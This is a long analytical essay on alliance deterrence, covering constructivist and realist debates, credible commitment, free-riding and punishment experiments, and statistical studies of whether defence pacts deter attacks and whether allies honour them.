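In *Anarchy and identity*, Mercer drew on similar research to reach a much gloomier conclusion. Around 1970, the social psychologist Henri Tajfel sorted English schoolboys into groups on trivial grounds, such as a supposed preference for the paintings of Klee or Kandinsky. The boys awarded more money to members of their own group, and often accepted a smaller award for the group if that widened its lead over the other. Mercer argued that if people discriminate on so slight a basis, states could hardly avoid it. A shared European identity, for example, would shift self-help to relations between Europe and everybody else rather than end it.

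Wendt accepted much of this and agreed that states tend to put themselves first. But he pointed out that the same research describes how individuals come to identify with a group of strangers, and he saw no reason for this process to stop at national borders. Mercer had also acknowledged that some members of the European Union had formed a collective identity.

The objection weakens the case for a collective-defence pact less than it weakens hopes of universal peace. A pact has to protect insiders from an outsider, and a sharp sense of who belongs may make its members more willing to fight for one another. The drawback is for outsiders who are frightened rather than aggressive, because a close-knit group looks more dangerous from outside than a loose one. If Mercer is right, a group that has defined itself against an enemy may also break up when the enemy disappears.

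### Can anyone be sure of a friend?

Dale Copeland raised a different objection in his 2000 review essay, *The Constructivist Challenge to Structural Realism*. He argued that Wendt had neglected the uncertainty about intentions on which Mearsheimer's theory also rests. Shared ideas grow out of past dealings, but a state deciding whether to arm has to worry about the future, when even a sincere friend may have a different government with different aims.

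Wendt had already replied to realists who argued along these lines. Officials in the Bahamas, he wrote, do not wake up wondering whether the United States will conquer them that day. They know, though not with certainty, that it will restrain itself, and they would be irrational to act on any other assumption. In his view, people correctly judge even strangers' intentions most of the time.

The Bahamas could not resist an American invasion, so its officials would have little reason to arm whatever they believed, which makes the example less telling. A state that could defend itself has a real choice, and it has to look some years ahead. Suppose that a friendly neighbour has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming hostile. Rebuilding a neglected army might take roughly five years, and the chance that the neighbour turns hostile in that time is about 10 per cent. Over twenty years it is about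 one in three. So even if Wendt is right that states usually read one another correctly today, Copeland can still be right that a prudent government keeps some weapons.

### NATO without the Soviet Union

In 1992 Wendt asked whether the end of the Soviet threat would revive old insecurities among the members of NATO. He answered that it might, unless they had come to identify with one another for reasons unrelated to that threat. He thought that forty years of cooperation might have changed what the states of Western Europe wanted. Waltz expected the alliance to fade, though over years rather than immediately.

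NATO grew from sixteen members when the Soviet Union collapsed to thirty-two by 2024. By 1999 Wendt believed that its members expected the alliance to be permanent, though its founders may have thought it temporary. For more than twenty years after 1991 the members faced no threat on the Soviet scale, and the major powers among them did not resume preparing for war with one another. This counts heavily against the prediction that Western Europe's old rivalries would return. It is weaker evidence of a shared identity, because the members also had selfish reasons to stay. The organisation already existed, American protection cost the Europeans little, and the Eastern European countries that joined from 1999 onwards still feared Russia.

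Finland and Sweden had belonged to the European Union since 1995 and worked closely with NATO, but they stayed outside the alliance while the danger seemed small. They applied to join in May 2022, less than three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The threat had grown a great deal by then, but their sense of belonging to the West cannot have changed much in so short a time.

Members have not always kept the rule of peace among themselves either. Greece and Turkey came close to war in 1996 over two uninhabited islets in the Aegean. In January 2025, shortly before returning to office, Donald Trump declined to rule out military force to gain control of Greenland, which belongs to the Kingdom of Denmark. He also spoke of using economic force to join Canada to the United States. A year later he said he would not use force to take Greenland.

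Wendt could answer that identities are always being formed and that this one has weakened. But that answer would fit any outcome unless someone can measure the identity separately from the behaviour. He would also be conceding much of Copeland's point. Denmark had been an ally of the United States for more than seventy years, yet a change of president was enough to make its government consider how it would respond if the United States tried to take its territory.

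## The view that a pledge deters when it is credible and costly to defy

On the third view, the members of a pledge may have entirely selfish reasons for keeping it. They may fear that they will be the next victims, or that nobody will trust their other promises if they break this one. Such a pledge could survive a change of president, as long as the new president had the same reasons to keep it.

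### When defection stops paying

Let *B* be what a defector gains if nobody punishes it, *C* what it loses overall if the members do punish it, and *p* the chance of punishment as the defector judges it. If holding back would leave it exactly where it started, defection is worth (1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *C* on average. The defector does better to hold back when this is negative, which happens when

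*p* > *B* / (*B* + *C*).

*C* is the defector's net loss, counting whatever it keeps. The earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example instead subtracted the full penalty, which is *B* + *C* here, but it leads to the same condition.

If *B* is 10 and *C* is 30, *p* must exceed 10/40, or 0.25. A defector may therefore hold back even if it thinks the members are probably bluffing, because the loss would be three times the gain.

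Suppose the pledge has five members, each decides independently whether to act, and the punishment works only if at least three do. The table shows how the defector fares.

| Chance that each member acts | Chance that at least three act (*p*) | Defector's average result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.16 | gains 3.5 |
| 0.36 | 0.25 | breaks even |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | loses 10 |
| 0.75 | 0.90 | loses 26 |

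At 0.5 the pledge deters comfortably, although each member is as likely to stay at home as to act. At 0.3 it fails.

The result changes if the members do not decide independently. If all five always followed the same leader, *p* would be the chance that the leader acts. With a leader who acts 30 per cent of the time, *p* would rise from 0.16 to 0.30, which is enough to deter. With a leader who acts 75 per cent of the time, *p* would fall from 0.90 to 0.75. Members therefore do better to tie their decisions together only if they are individually unreliable.

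Members might also try to make up for a low *p* with a harsher punishment. If *C* were 90, *p* would need to exceed only 0.10, and even the members who act 30 per cent of the time would deter the defector. But harsher punishments usually hurt the punishers more too, which gives the defector more reason to doubt that they will carry them out, just as few governments would believe a threat of nuclear war over fishing rights.

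The condition is also too lenient when the defector loses by holding back. In 1941 Japan's leaders expected a war with the United States to be terrible, but the American oil embargo would weaken their position every month they waited, and they attacked. If the defector in the example would lose 15 points by holding back, *p* would have to exceed 0.625 to stop it, and five members who each act half the time would no longer be enough.

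### Making the promise believable

A promise of defence, like a profession of peace, is easy to make, so a defector has good reason to discount it. In the 1950s the economist Thomas Schelling proposed that states could gain credibility by making their promises impossible or far too damaging to break. The political scientist Dan Reiter lists the methods that Schelling and others described, including signing binding treaties, stationing small forces abroad, and even giving computers the power to start a war. The American garrison in West Berlin is the classic case. A few thousand soldiers could not have stopped the Soviet army, but an American president would have found it very hard to do nothing if they were killed.

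Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished tying hands from sinking costs, another way of showing resolve. Leaders tie their hands by doing something that will hurt them only if they back down, such as making a public promise that voters would be angry to see broken. Sinking costs means spending money in advance, for example on mobilising troops, that leaders can't recover whatever happens afterwards.

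Public promises and military spending make a pledge credible in different ways. Suppose a member would lose 4 points by joining a punishment and 1 point, in embarrassment, by staying out. It will stay out. If its leader has promised voters to act, and the member would now lose 6 points by backing down, it will join. If the leader had instead spent 3 points on military exercises, those points would be gone either way, and the member would still lose less by staying out. Such spending can persuade the defector only by what it reveals about the member's willingness to act, much as scrapping weapons can reassure a neighbour in Kydd's argument.

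In Fearon's model, leaders who send either signal always follow through when challenged. They do better on average by tying their hands, despite the greater risk of war, because a leader who cannot back down has to fight if the other side does not believe the signal. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that mobilisation works as both signals at once. A state has to pay for it whatever the outcome, but it also makes victory more likely and so makes fighting more attractive. In his model, which includes both effects, some leaders bluff. A defector therefore cannot treat even an expensive build-up as proof that the members will act.

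The political scientist James Morrow applied similar reasoning to alliances in 1994. Allies spend money in peacetime on coordinating their forces, which shows they take the alliance seriously and helps them fight well together. Alastair Smith, another political scientist, argued in 1995 that a state that expects help will resist an adversary's demands more firmly, and that an adversary who knows this is less likely to make them.

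An invented example shows how much a challenger could learn from a treaty. Of ten states, only three would fight for a partner. If those three sign a costly treaty, and the cost puts off six of the other seven, then three of the four signatories are reliable. The challenger should put the chance that a signatory would help at 75 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a state chosen at random before the treaty. In the five-member example, this would raise *p* from 0.16 to 0.90. If signing cost nothing, all ten might sign and the challenger would learn nothing.

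Smith also saw that challengers tend to target alliances they expect to fail. Alliances that end up in war are therefore less reliable, on average, than those nobody dares to challenge, which makes it harder to judge pledges by their wartime record.

### A line that everyone can see

Members who are willing to act may still fail if they cannot agree on what to act against. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, studied this problem between a ruler and his subjects. In his model, a ruler can take the property of either of two groups, and they can stop him only if both resist. Resisting brings losses even when it succeeds, and a group that resists alone suffers those losses without stopping him.

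The ruler's best move is to rob one group and give the other a share. In a version of the game used for experiments in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction* (Cason and Mui, 2012), the victim loses 6 units, half of which are wasted. The ruler collects the remaining 3 and passes 1 to the other group, which is then better off if it keeps quiet. States have accepted similar bribes. When Germany took the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia in October 1938, Poland seized the district of Teschen, and Germany invaded Poland eleven months later.

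Weingast proposes that the groups agree in advance on which acts they will both resist, whoever the victim is. Each group then has a selfish reason to resist on the other's behalf, because a group that accepts the bribe now can expect no help when it is the victim. A ruler who expects both groups to resist will avoid those acts out of self-interest. With Cason and Mui's payoffs, this arrangement can last if each player weights payoffs in the next round more than a quarter as heavily as those in the present one.

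Weingast's historical case was England's Glorious Revolution. The Tories had accepted the Crown's campaign against their rivals, the Whigs, until James II turned on the Tories as well. The two parties then combined to replace him. In 1689 they set out in the Declaration of Rights what a monarch must not do, so both could now recognise an offence without first negotiating about it.

Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extended the argument to any group that has no central enforcer and punishes offenders by withdrawing cooperation or damaging their reputations. They argue that people will punish together only if they share a standard of what deserves punishment. An institution without an army can therefore be useful merely by declaring what counts as an offence, provided that its rules are clear, stable, open and the same for everybody.

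A defector can stop just short of a clear line, or cross it and conceal that it has. In 2014 Russia sent soldiers without insignia into Crimea and at first denied that they were Russian. A rule against invasion was of limited use while other governments could still argue about whether one was under way.

### Abandonment and entrapment

The political scientist Glenn Snyder argued in 1984 that allies fear both abandonment, in which their partners fail to come when needed, and entrapment, in which a partner drags them into a war over interests they do not share. Steps that reduce one fear tend to increase the other. A state that promises firm support reassures its partner but also gives it more freedom to pick quarrels. If the state keeps its distance, it is less likely to be drawn into those quarrels but more likely to be abandoned.

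*Ally provocateur* (Benson, Bentley and Ray, 2013) summarises the reasons scholars have given for why a government might fight a war it dislikes rather than refuse. The government may value the alliance more than it minds the war, or it may worry that a disappointed partner will change sides.

Governments that fear entrapment write conditions into their treaties. Benson's *Unpacking Alliances* (2011) collects several examples. In the Triple Alliance of 1882, Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy owed one another help only against an unprovoked attack, so each could judge for itself whether an attack had been provoked. The United States agreed with Taiwan in 1954 to act "in accordance with its constitutional processes", so Congress might have had the last word. At the other extreme, the Pact of Steel of 1939 committed Germany and Italy to support each other in any war. Conditions protect a member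 from its partners' recklessness, but they also let a defector hope that the member will use them to avoid fighting.

An unconditional promise can make the partner more aggressive. Suppose two states dispute territory worth 100 points, and one of them has a 40 per cent chance of winning a war but would lose 10 points by fighting, whatever the outcome. It will settle for anything above 30. If an ally guarantees to fight beside it and raises its chance of winning to 70 per cent, it will demand at least 60. War need not follow, since the other side may give way, but the guarantee has encouraged the partner to demand more. Economists call this moral hazard, and the usual example is a driver who takes less care because he has insurance.

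Benson and colleagues looked for the effect in how states behaved towards neighbours and major powers from 1816 to 2000. They counted a state as revisionist if it had publicly said it wanted to change something about the other state, such as its borders or government. Each case was one state's conduct towards another in one year. Revisionist states with an unconditional promise of defence started a dispute in 109 of 159 cases (69 per cent), compared with 49 per cent for those without one. A dispute means that a state at least threatened force, and most fall well short of war. The link remained after the researchers allowed for distance, relative power, shared alliances and whether both states were democracies.

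The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of the promises. States are more likely to announce demands when they are already preparing for a dispute, and a protector may give its firmest promises to partners who are already in trouble. The results for satisfied states are easier to interpret. Those with an unconditional promise started disputes in only 21 of 10,294 cases, which gives little sign that a guarantee turns a satisfied state into an aggressor. Members of a pledge mainly need to worry about partners who had ambitions before they joined.

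### Who pays

Even members who trust each other completely may disagree about who should pay for defence. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966), Olson and his fellow economist Richard Zeckhauser treated deterrence as a public good, meaning that one member's protection does not reduce another's and nobody can easily exclude a member who has not paid. A large member has more to protect, so it keeps buying defence after the small ones have stopped. The small members benefit from that defence and have little reason to add to it.

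Suppose an alliance has one large member and four small ones, and a battalion costs 5 points. The first battalion is worth 8 points to the large member and 2 to each of the others, so the large member buys it alone. A second would be worth 4 points to the large member and 1 to each small one. Together they would gain 8 points at a cost of 5, but no member would gain enough to buy it alone, so nobody does. The alliance ends up with an unfair division of costs and too little defence.

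NATO's spending in 1964 broadly fitted this pattern. The United States spent about 9 per cent of its national income on defence, while Luxembourg spent less than 2 per cent. Portugal was an exception because it was spending heavily on wars in its African colonies, which had little to do with its allies.

A pledge can still deter when some members free-ride, because a defector cares about the total force it would face, and one rich member may be able to supply enough. But the pledge then depends on that member's willingness to keep doing so, and free-riding leaves the others less able to replace it.

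Recruiting more members does not necessarily help either. If the five-member pledge grows to seven, with three still enough and each member acting 30 per cent of the time, *p* rises from 0.16 to 0.35 and the pledge starts to deter. But if the newcomers make everyone feel less needed, so that each acts only 20 per cent of the time, *p* falls to 0.15.

### Why would anyone punish?

After a defection, a selfish member has to decide whether to help punish the defector. In the five-member pledge, its choice matters only if exactly two of the other four act. If each of them acts half the time, the chance of this is 37.5 per cent. A member that values a successful punishment at 8 points can then expect to gain only 3 by taking part, so it will stay out if it must give up 4 points to do so. The others can all reason the same way, so a defector who understands this will expect no punishment, even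 though every member would prefer to see one.

Robert Axelrod, who had run the Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, tested punishment in 1986 with a computer model of twenty players. A player that cheated gained 3 points and made each of the others lose 1. Any player that noticed could take 9 points from the cheat, but lost 2 by doing so. Cheating therefore lost points on average whenever the chance of being punished by at least one player was above a third. But punishers lost points that the others kept, and because the more successful strategies spread from one generation to the next, players gradually stopped punishing and cheating took over. One remedy, which Axelrod also tested, is to punish those who fail to punish.

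Axelrod then added what he called a metanorm, under which players could also take 9 points from anyone who had seen a cheat and done nothing. A player with more than about a 22 per cent chance of being caught ignoring a cheat would now lose fewer points, on average, by spending the 2 points to punish the cheat. Axelrod concluded that metanorms could prevent cheating if conditions were favourable enough at the start.

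Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt Axelrod's model and ran it for much longer than the computers of 1986 had allowed. With his original settings, metanorms failed to prevent cheating most of the time in the long run, whatever the starting conditions. Small changes to the settings could reverse the result.

Axelrod's model also makes a generous assumption by giving each player a single level of vengefulness, so that a player willing to punish cheats is equally willing to punish bystanders. Governments are often much less willing to punish a neutral country than an aggressor. They sometimes do so, as when the United States threatened in December 2023 to penalise foreign banks that helped to supply Russia's arms industry. Such measures are easiest for a state that the bystanders depend on as a partner.

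Repeated play can also give members a reason to help punish a defector, because a member who shirks today may destroy a pledge it will want tomorrow. Suppose a member loses 4 points by helping to punish, the pledge is worth 1 point a year to each member, and it will collapse if anyone shirks. If the relationship has a 90 per cent chance of continuing each year, the pledge's expected future value is 9 points, so the member should help punish. If the chance is only 50 per cent, that value falls to 1 point and the member should shirk.

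Game theorists have proved a family of results, known as folk theorems, showing that sufficiently patient players can sustain the kind of cooperation that emerged in Axelrod's tournaments. The same players can also get stuck in many worse patterns, including one in which nobody ever punishes, so repetition makes a working pledge possible but doesn't make it likely. Repetition also stops helping if a defector can end the game, by conquest or, as some people expect in AI, by gaining a lead that nobody can reverse.

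A defector can use repetition as well. Cason and Mui had students play Weingast's game in groups of three, one as the ruler (under a neutral name) and two as subjects. When the groups changed every round and the subjects could not communicate, rulers tried to rob one subject and bribe the other in 92.5 per cent of the later rounds. Keeping the same three people together for fifty rounds reduced this only to 67.4 per cent.

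The rulers had learned to retaliate against subjects who refused their bribes. Both subjects had resisted at the start of 13 of the eight-round games in which the robbery mostly continued. In 10 of those, the ruler next robbed the subject who had refused the bribe. When the experimenters hid the subjects' identities so that rulers could not single anyone out, joint resistance rose from 8.4 to 24.8 per cent.

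Private communication helped more reliably. When subjects could send each other a simple message about their intentions and stayed together for all fifty rounds, the rate of attempted robbery fell below 45 per cent. The bribed subject's message mattered most, because joint resistance almost never happened unless that subject had signalled a willingness to resist. *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (Cason and Mui, 2015) reports a later experiment in which letting subjects write freely to each other, instead of sending a restricted message, raised successful joint resistance from 15 to 58 per cent. Members of a pledge seem to need a way to talk that the defector cannot overhear, particularly with any member the defector is trying to buy off.

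People also punish when they have nothing to gain from it. In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported an experiment in which 240 students played in groups of four. Each student received 20 units of money and could keep them or contribute to a project that paid every member 0.4 units for each unit put in. Contributing one unit thus produced 1.6 units for the group but left the contributor 0.6 worse off. In some rounds the students could then pay to punish one another, and each unit spent took three from the person punished. No two students met twice, so a punisher could not benefit from the other person's better behaviour later.

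More than four in five students punished somebody at least once, and about a third did so more than five times in six rounds. In roughly three-quarters of cases, someone who had contributed more than average punished someone who had contributed less. By the final round with punishment, nearly four-fifths of the students were contributing at least 15 of their 20 units. Without punishment, about three-quarters ended up contributing 5 or less. In an earlier experiment, published in 2000, Fehr and Gächter kept some groups together for ten rounds, and these contributed about 17 units out of 20 with punishment and 7 or 8 without it.

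Strict self-interest cannot explain why strangers would pay to punish people they will never meet again, and loyalty to a lasting group does not explain it well either. Fehr and Gächter thought the students in their experiment punished out of anger at those who had taken advantage of them. If governments or company directors react the same way, a defector should expect more punishment than the members' interests alone would suggest.

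Unlike most states and companies, however, the punished students could not retaliate. When the economist Nikos Nikiforakis allowed retaliation in a similar 2008 experiment, people became less willing to punish and contributions fell.

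## Do defence pacts prevent attacks?

Political scientists have examined nearly two centuries of disputes between states, comparing targets that had defensive allies with targets that had none. The best-known studies find that a defence pact makes an attack slightly less likely. Others find no effect, or find that a new pact may bring more conflict.

### Counting disputes

Most of this research, like the study of unconditional promises by Benson and colleagues, looks at one state's conduct towards another in a single year. France and Germany in 1905 therefore count twice, once with France as the possible challenger and once with Germany. Researchers record whether the target had an ally obliged to defend it and whether the challenger started a dispute, which may involve only a threat of force.

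Leeds (2003), in *Do Alliances Deter Aggression?*, applied this method to the years from 1816 to 1944. An outside state's promise to defend the target made a dispute less likely, while a promise to join the challenger's attack or to stay neutral made a dispute more likely. In her view, a treaty matters because it gives the challenger information about who would intervene. The German-Soviet pact of August 1939 fits the neutrality result. The Soviet Union promised not to support any power at war with Germany, and Germany invaded Poland nine days later.

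Jesse Johnson and Leeds extended the record to 2001 in *Defense Pacts: A Prescription for Peace?* They found that states in defence pacts were less likely to be attacked and no more likely to attack others, according to Rice University's *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* (2011). The second finding suggests that moral hazard is not a general problem, although a guarantee may still embolden a state that already has demands to press.

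Johnson and Leeds left out secret treaties and any treaty that would not apply to the challenger in question, as Williams (2026) explains in *Alliances and War*, a chapter of an online textbook. The second exclusion matters because some pacts cover only certain attackers. The agreement that Britain and Poland signed on 25 August 1939 promised help against a "European power", which, as Benson notes, the two countries secretly defined as Germany. Britain therefore had no duty to fight the Soviet Union when it invaded eastern Poland that September.

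The estimated effect of defence pacts is modest. Campbell (2019), in *Alliances and Conflict, or Conflict and Alliances?*, reports a 20 per cent fall in the chance of attack. In similar data, Benson estimated that a state without an alliance faced a 0.63 per cent chance each year that a given other state would start a dispute with it. A 20 per cent reduction would lower that to 0.50 per cent. If the annual chance stayed constant, the chance of at least one such dispute in twenty years would fall from about 12 per cent to just under 10 per cent.

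### Does a new pact make things worse?

Kenwick, Vasquez and Powers (2015), in *Do Alliances Really Deter*, compared how often conflict broke out before and after states formed new alliances. Each observation covers ten years, with a new alliance formed in year five in some cases and none formed in others. They found that new defensive alliances did not deter conflict, and argued that such alliances may provoke it. Chicago Policy Review's *Do Alliances Actually Make States More Secure?* concluded that policymakers should judge alliances by their other benefits.

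John Vasquez had long argued that alliances can be steps towards war. As Benson summarises the argument, a single alliance might have a calming effect, but it often leads adversaries to form their own, which adds to the uncertainty and to the forces on both sides.

Leeds and Johnson (2017), in *Theory, data, and deterrence*, replied that their result held under many of the changes their critics had made to the design. They added that pacts could deter even if parts of the steps-to-war argument were true. This is plausible because Johnson and Leeds compared states that had pacts, many of them old, with states that had none, whereas Kenwick and colleagues looked at the years just after signing. A pact could provoke conflict when it is new and deter attacks once other states are used to it.

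The choice of years and treaties matters too. When Benson extended the period covered by Leeds's 2003 comparison to 2000, the deterrent effect of defensive treaties disappeared. Her finding about offensive treaties lost its statistical significance when he removed 215 of the 69,730 observations. More than a third of the removed observations were from 1939 to 1944.

Williams ran his own test on the years 1816 to 2014 and found no clear link between defensive treaties and conflict, whether members were the possible targets or the possible attackers. He thinks his measure was probably too crude, because it counted nearly any defensive treaty as protection, even those that did not apply to the challenger. Choi also tried to resolve the debate in 2025, but Williams still calls it unsettled.

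### Pacts do not go to states at random

A harder problem is that governments often sign pacts because they expect an attack, so comparing states with and without pacts can be badly misleading. Suppose 100 endangered states each have a 10 per cent chance of being attacked this year, and 100 safe states each have a 1 per cent chance. A pact halves either risk, and 80 of the endangered states sign one but only 20 of the safe states do. The 100 signatories can expect 4.1 attacks and the other 100 states only 2.8. A simple comparison of the two groups would suggest that pacts attract attackers, even though each pact halved the signatory's risk.

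The bias can also make pacts look more effective than they are, because strong states may refuse to protect states that are likely to need help. If pacts had no effect, and 80 safe states signed but only 20 endangered ones did, the signatories could expect 2.8 attacks and the others 8.2. The pact would then seem to cut the risk by two-thirds.

Researchers have trouble telling which attacks defence pacts prevented because a deterred attack leaves no record. A year in which fear of NATO kept the Soviet Union from attacking West Germany looks the same in the data as a year in which the Soviet Union had no wish to attack.

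The data may also overstate how well pacts prevent attacks if challengers attack before a pact can take effect. NATO's leaders declared in April 2008 that Georgia would one day join, and Russia invaded Georgia that August. Russia had other quarrels with Georgia, but if the prospect of membership contributed to the invasion, the data count an attack partly caused by a future pact as an attack on a state without one. In 2011 *Study shows that defensive military alliances enhance peace* applied Johnson and Leeds's findings to Georgia and concluded that a NATO commitment would make war with Russia less likely. That may be true of a commitment in force, but Georgia could have been attacked in the months or years before it had one.

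Statistical controls deal with part of the selection problem, because researchers can allow for borders, military strength and past disputes, but not for a challenger's hidden intentions. Comparing the same states before and after signing, as Kenwick and colleagues did, also removes the effect of anything permanent, such as a bad location, but it does not help when the danger is rising. Britain and Poland signed their agreement one week before the German invasion, so a before-and-after comparison would show a pact followed by war, although Germany had been planning the invasion for months.

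Campbell tried to solve the problem by modelling together whether a state had a relevant defence pact and whether a challenger started a dispute with it. The model allowed for hidden causes that influenced both. To separate the effect of the pact from these causes, he needed something that affects whether a state signs a pact but has no other influence on whether anyone attacks it. He chose infant mortality, reasoning that a government under pressure to spend more on public services will look to allies for some of its defence.

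Campbell used Johnson and Leeds's data for 1816 to 2000 and found no effect of defence pacts that he could distinguish from zero. His model was also better than theirs at identifying disputes in data held back for testing, although neither did this well. He ran 19 versions of the model with different assumptions about the hidden causes, and only one showed the expected deterrence.

There are two reasons to be cautious about this result. First, although Campbell allowed for income and civil war, infant mortality could still be linked to attacks in other ways, since poor countries may differ from rich ones in whom they quarrel with and how. Second, the direction of the change is puzzling. His preferred version assumes that hidden causes make both pacts and disputes more likely, as in the example where pacts seem to attract attackers. Correcting for that should make pacts look better, but they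 looked worse, perhaps because he also changed some of the other variables.

The size of the effect is also hard to interpret. Campbell reports an average effect of −0.016, which he reads as a 1.6 per cent reduction in risk and compares with Johnson and Leeds's 20 per cent. But he defines the average effect as a difference in outcomes, which would make it a reduction of 1.6 percentage points, more than the entire yearly risk in Benson's data. If so, his range of uncertainty runs from a reduction of 5.3 points to an increase of 1.6 points, which is too wide to rule out a 20 per cent fall in risk, or about 0.13 points. His study is therefore better evidence that deterrence is hard to establish than that it is absent.

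An average effect near zero could also result from some pacts deterring attacks and others provoking them. Williams advises researchers to ask when pacts deter instead of whether they do.

### The wording of the promise

Benson sorted 319 alliance commitments from 1816 to 2000 by whether their wording aimed to stop an adversary from changing the existing order, for instance by seizing territory, or to force a change. He also recorded what would oblige the allies to act. The table shows how each type was associated with disputes, compared with having no alliance.

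| What the allies promise | Number of commitments | Change in the yearly chance of a dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Help if an adversary attacks a member | 139 | 18% lower that a challenger targets the member |
| Help against a threat, even if the member strikes first | 64 | 25% higher that a challenger targets the member |
| Help, but with room to decide when the time comes | 64 | No clear change |
| Force if an adversary rejects a stated demand | 19 | No clear change in disputes that the member starts |
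| Help in any war, whoever starts it | 33 | 249% higher that the member starts a dispute |

Among treaty types, only a plain promise to help a member under attack was associated with fewer disputes. The difference was clearest for minor powers that a major power had pledged to defend. Their yearly risk of a violent attack by a given challenger was 39 per cent lower (0.31 per cent rather than 0.51 per cent). No other combination of treaty and ally deterred violence.

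If a pledge states plainly what will trigger it, a challenger knows which act will bring the allies in and can expect them to leave it alone if it avoids that act. Pledges that give the allies discretion leave the challenger some hope that they will stay out, and these pledges had no clear effect.

Even a threat to use force first does not necessarily lead to conflict if the adversary knows how to avoid it. In 1832 Britain and France agreed to use an embargo and French troops against the Netherlands unless it withdrew its soldiers from Belgium. Benson found only one dispute associated with alliances of this type, but the evidence is limited because these alliances ended once they had served their purpose and accounted for just 35 of his observations.

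Of the promises meant to deter, those that let a member strike first had the worst record. A major power that had such a promise from another major power was 174 per cent more likely to suffer a violent attack. Schelling had pointed out that an enemy that expects an attack anyway has a reason to move first, which might explain this result. But governments may also choose this wording when war already looks close, as Britain and Poland did in 1939. Benson acknowledges that selection may confound his results, and it is most likely to affect these figures.

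### Strong allies and close ones

A challenger also has to consider who the allies are. Rice University's *Allies’ military strength, foreign-policy positions important for deterring potential challengers* (2015) summarises research by Johnson, Leeds and Ahra Wu covering 1816 to 2000. Challengers were 25 per cent less likely to start a dispute with a state that had strong allies than with one whose allies were of average strength. They were 31 per cent less likely to start one when the allies' foreign policies were close to the target's than when the similarity was average. Both results held even when the target was weak compared with the challenger.

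Peacetime preparation seems to help as well. A state whose alliance required a high level of military coordination was 23 per cent less likely to become a target than one whose alliance required little. This fits the argument that allies show they are serious by spending money on joint preparations. These comparisons include only states with allies, which avoids the crudest form of the selection problem, but strong states still choose whom to protect and whom to train with.

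The researchers also found that the allies' strength mattered more when their policies differed, and that similar policies mattered more when the allies were weak. The condition for deterrence given earlier may explain this. In the example of a defector that stood to gain 10 points, a one-in-four chance of punishment deterred only if the loss exceeded 30. According to *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025), states have honoured roughly two-thirds of the alliances called on in war. If the chance of punishment is also two-thirds, a loss of just over 5 points is enough. A less reliable ally must therefore be able to do far more damage to deter an attack, and extra strength adds little to a pledge that already deters.

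The benefit of a major-power ally is less clear for members that are major powers themselves. Benson's estimates imply that a plain defensive promise from another major power roughly halved the chance of a nonviolent challenge to them, such as a threat or a show of force, but made no clear difference to violent attacks. One explanation is that a state willing to attack a major power has already accepted a very dangerous war, so another opponent may not deter it. This result is less encouraging for a pledge among equals than the 39 per cent fall for minor powers.

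### When a pact provokes

In *When Do Defensive Alliances Provoke Rather than Deter?*, Morrow (2017) tried to explain why the rival teams had reached opposite conclusions. He used a formal model of when a pact should deter and when it should provoke, which implied that both teams had included cases they should have left out. When he reanalysed their data, he found signs that pacts provoke only where the two sides have no recent history of conflict or alliances, and deter where they have such a history.

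Morrow's evidence is only suggestive, but the pattern has a plausible explanation. Old rivals already expect the worst of each other, so they learn little from a pact about the signatories' intentions, and its main effect is to make an attack riskier. A state that has had no quarrel with the signatories may read the same pact as a sign that they are preparing for one. If so, the frightened actor in Jervis's argument is most likely to misread a pledge at the outset, before anyone has defected.

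A strong member may reduce the danger by restraining its partners. Hwang (2025), in *The restraint effect of alliances on military responses during crises*, found that states with a major-power ally in a defence pact responded to crises with less military force, mainly during the Cold War. The superpowers had good reason to restrain their partners then, because a local quarrel could have drawn them into a nuclear war. A major power with less to fear from such quarrels might not restrain its partners.

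Members who wanted to use these findings would write a pledge that names the act that triggers it and doesn't allow anyone to strike first. They would recruit at least one member that has similar interests and is strong enough to hurt an attacker badly, and they would prepare together in peacetime. They would bring the pledge into force as soon as they announced it, because a delay would give an opponent a reason to attack before it took effect.

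Deciding when to sign the pledge is harder. Signing early gives members time to prepare, but on Morrow's evidence it may provoke an actor that had no quarrel with them. Waiting until there is a clear adversary reduces that risk, but the attack may come before members are ready. Benson's results suggest that members who sign early can limit the risk of provocation by promising to act only after an attack.

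## Do members act when the pledge is called on?

Estimates of how often allies came to each other's aid in wars since 1816 range from about a quarter of the time to three-quarters. They differ mainly because researchers counted different things as a kept promise.

### What counts as keeping a promise

In 1980, Alan Sabrosky published one of the first counts of how often a state's ally fought beside it when it went to war, covering 1816 to 1965. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023) reports that allies did so in 27 per cent of cases. A footnote in the same work gives 20 per cent, but 27 is closer to the roughly 25 per cent that later researchers attribute to the early studies.

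Sabrosky's test can count allies as unreliable even if they never promised to fight. Many treaties require only neutrality or consultation, and others apply only to a particular enemy or region. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) therefore compared what each state did with what its treaty required. A state kept its promise if it stayed neutral as agreed or fought beside its partner, even if it had promised only neutrality. It broke its promise if it stayed out when it owed help or fought on the other side. By this standard, allies were reliable 74.5 per cent of the time before 1945.

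Italy's conduct in the First World War shows how much a treaty's wording matters. Italy was allied to Germany and Austria-Hungary but stayed out of the war in August 1914, arguing that it owed help only against an unprovoked attack and that Austria-Hungary had struck first. This would count as a failure under Sabrosky's test, but a researcher who read the treaty might accept the excuse. Italy's declaration of war on Austria-Hungary in May 1915 is much harder to reconcile with the treaty.

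Molly Berkemeier and Matthew Fuhrmann extended the count to 2003 in *Reassessing the Fulfillment of Alliance Commitments in War* (2018), using much the same rules as Leeds and colleagues. A state counted as having fought if it lost at least 100 soldiers in battle or sent at least 1,000. According to Storm, they found that allies kept half of all commitments but only 41 per cent of promises of defence.

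| Study | Years | What counts as keeping the promise | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabrosky | 1816–1965 | Fighting beside the ally | 27% |
| Leeds and colleagues | 1816–1944 | Doing what the treaty required | 74.5% |
| Berkemeier and Fuhrmann | 1816–2003 | Doing what the treaty required | 50% (41% for promises of defence) |

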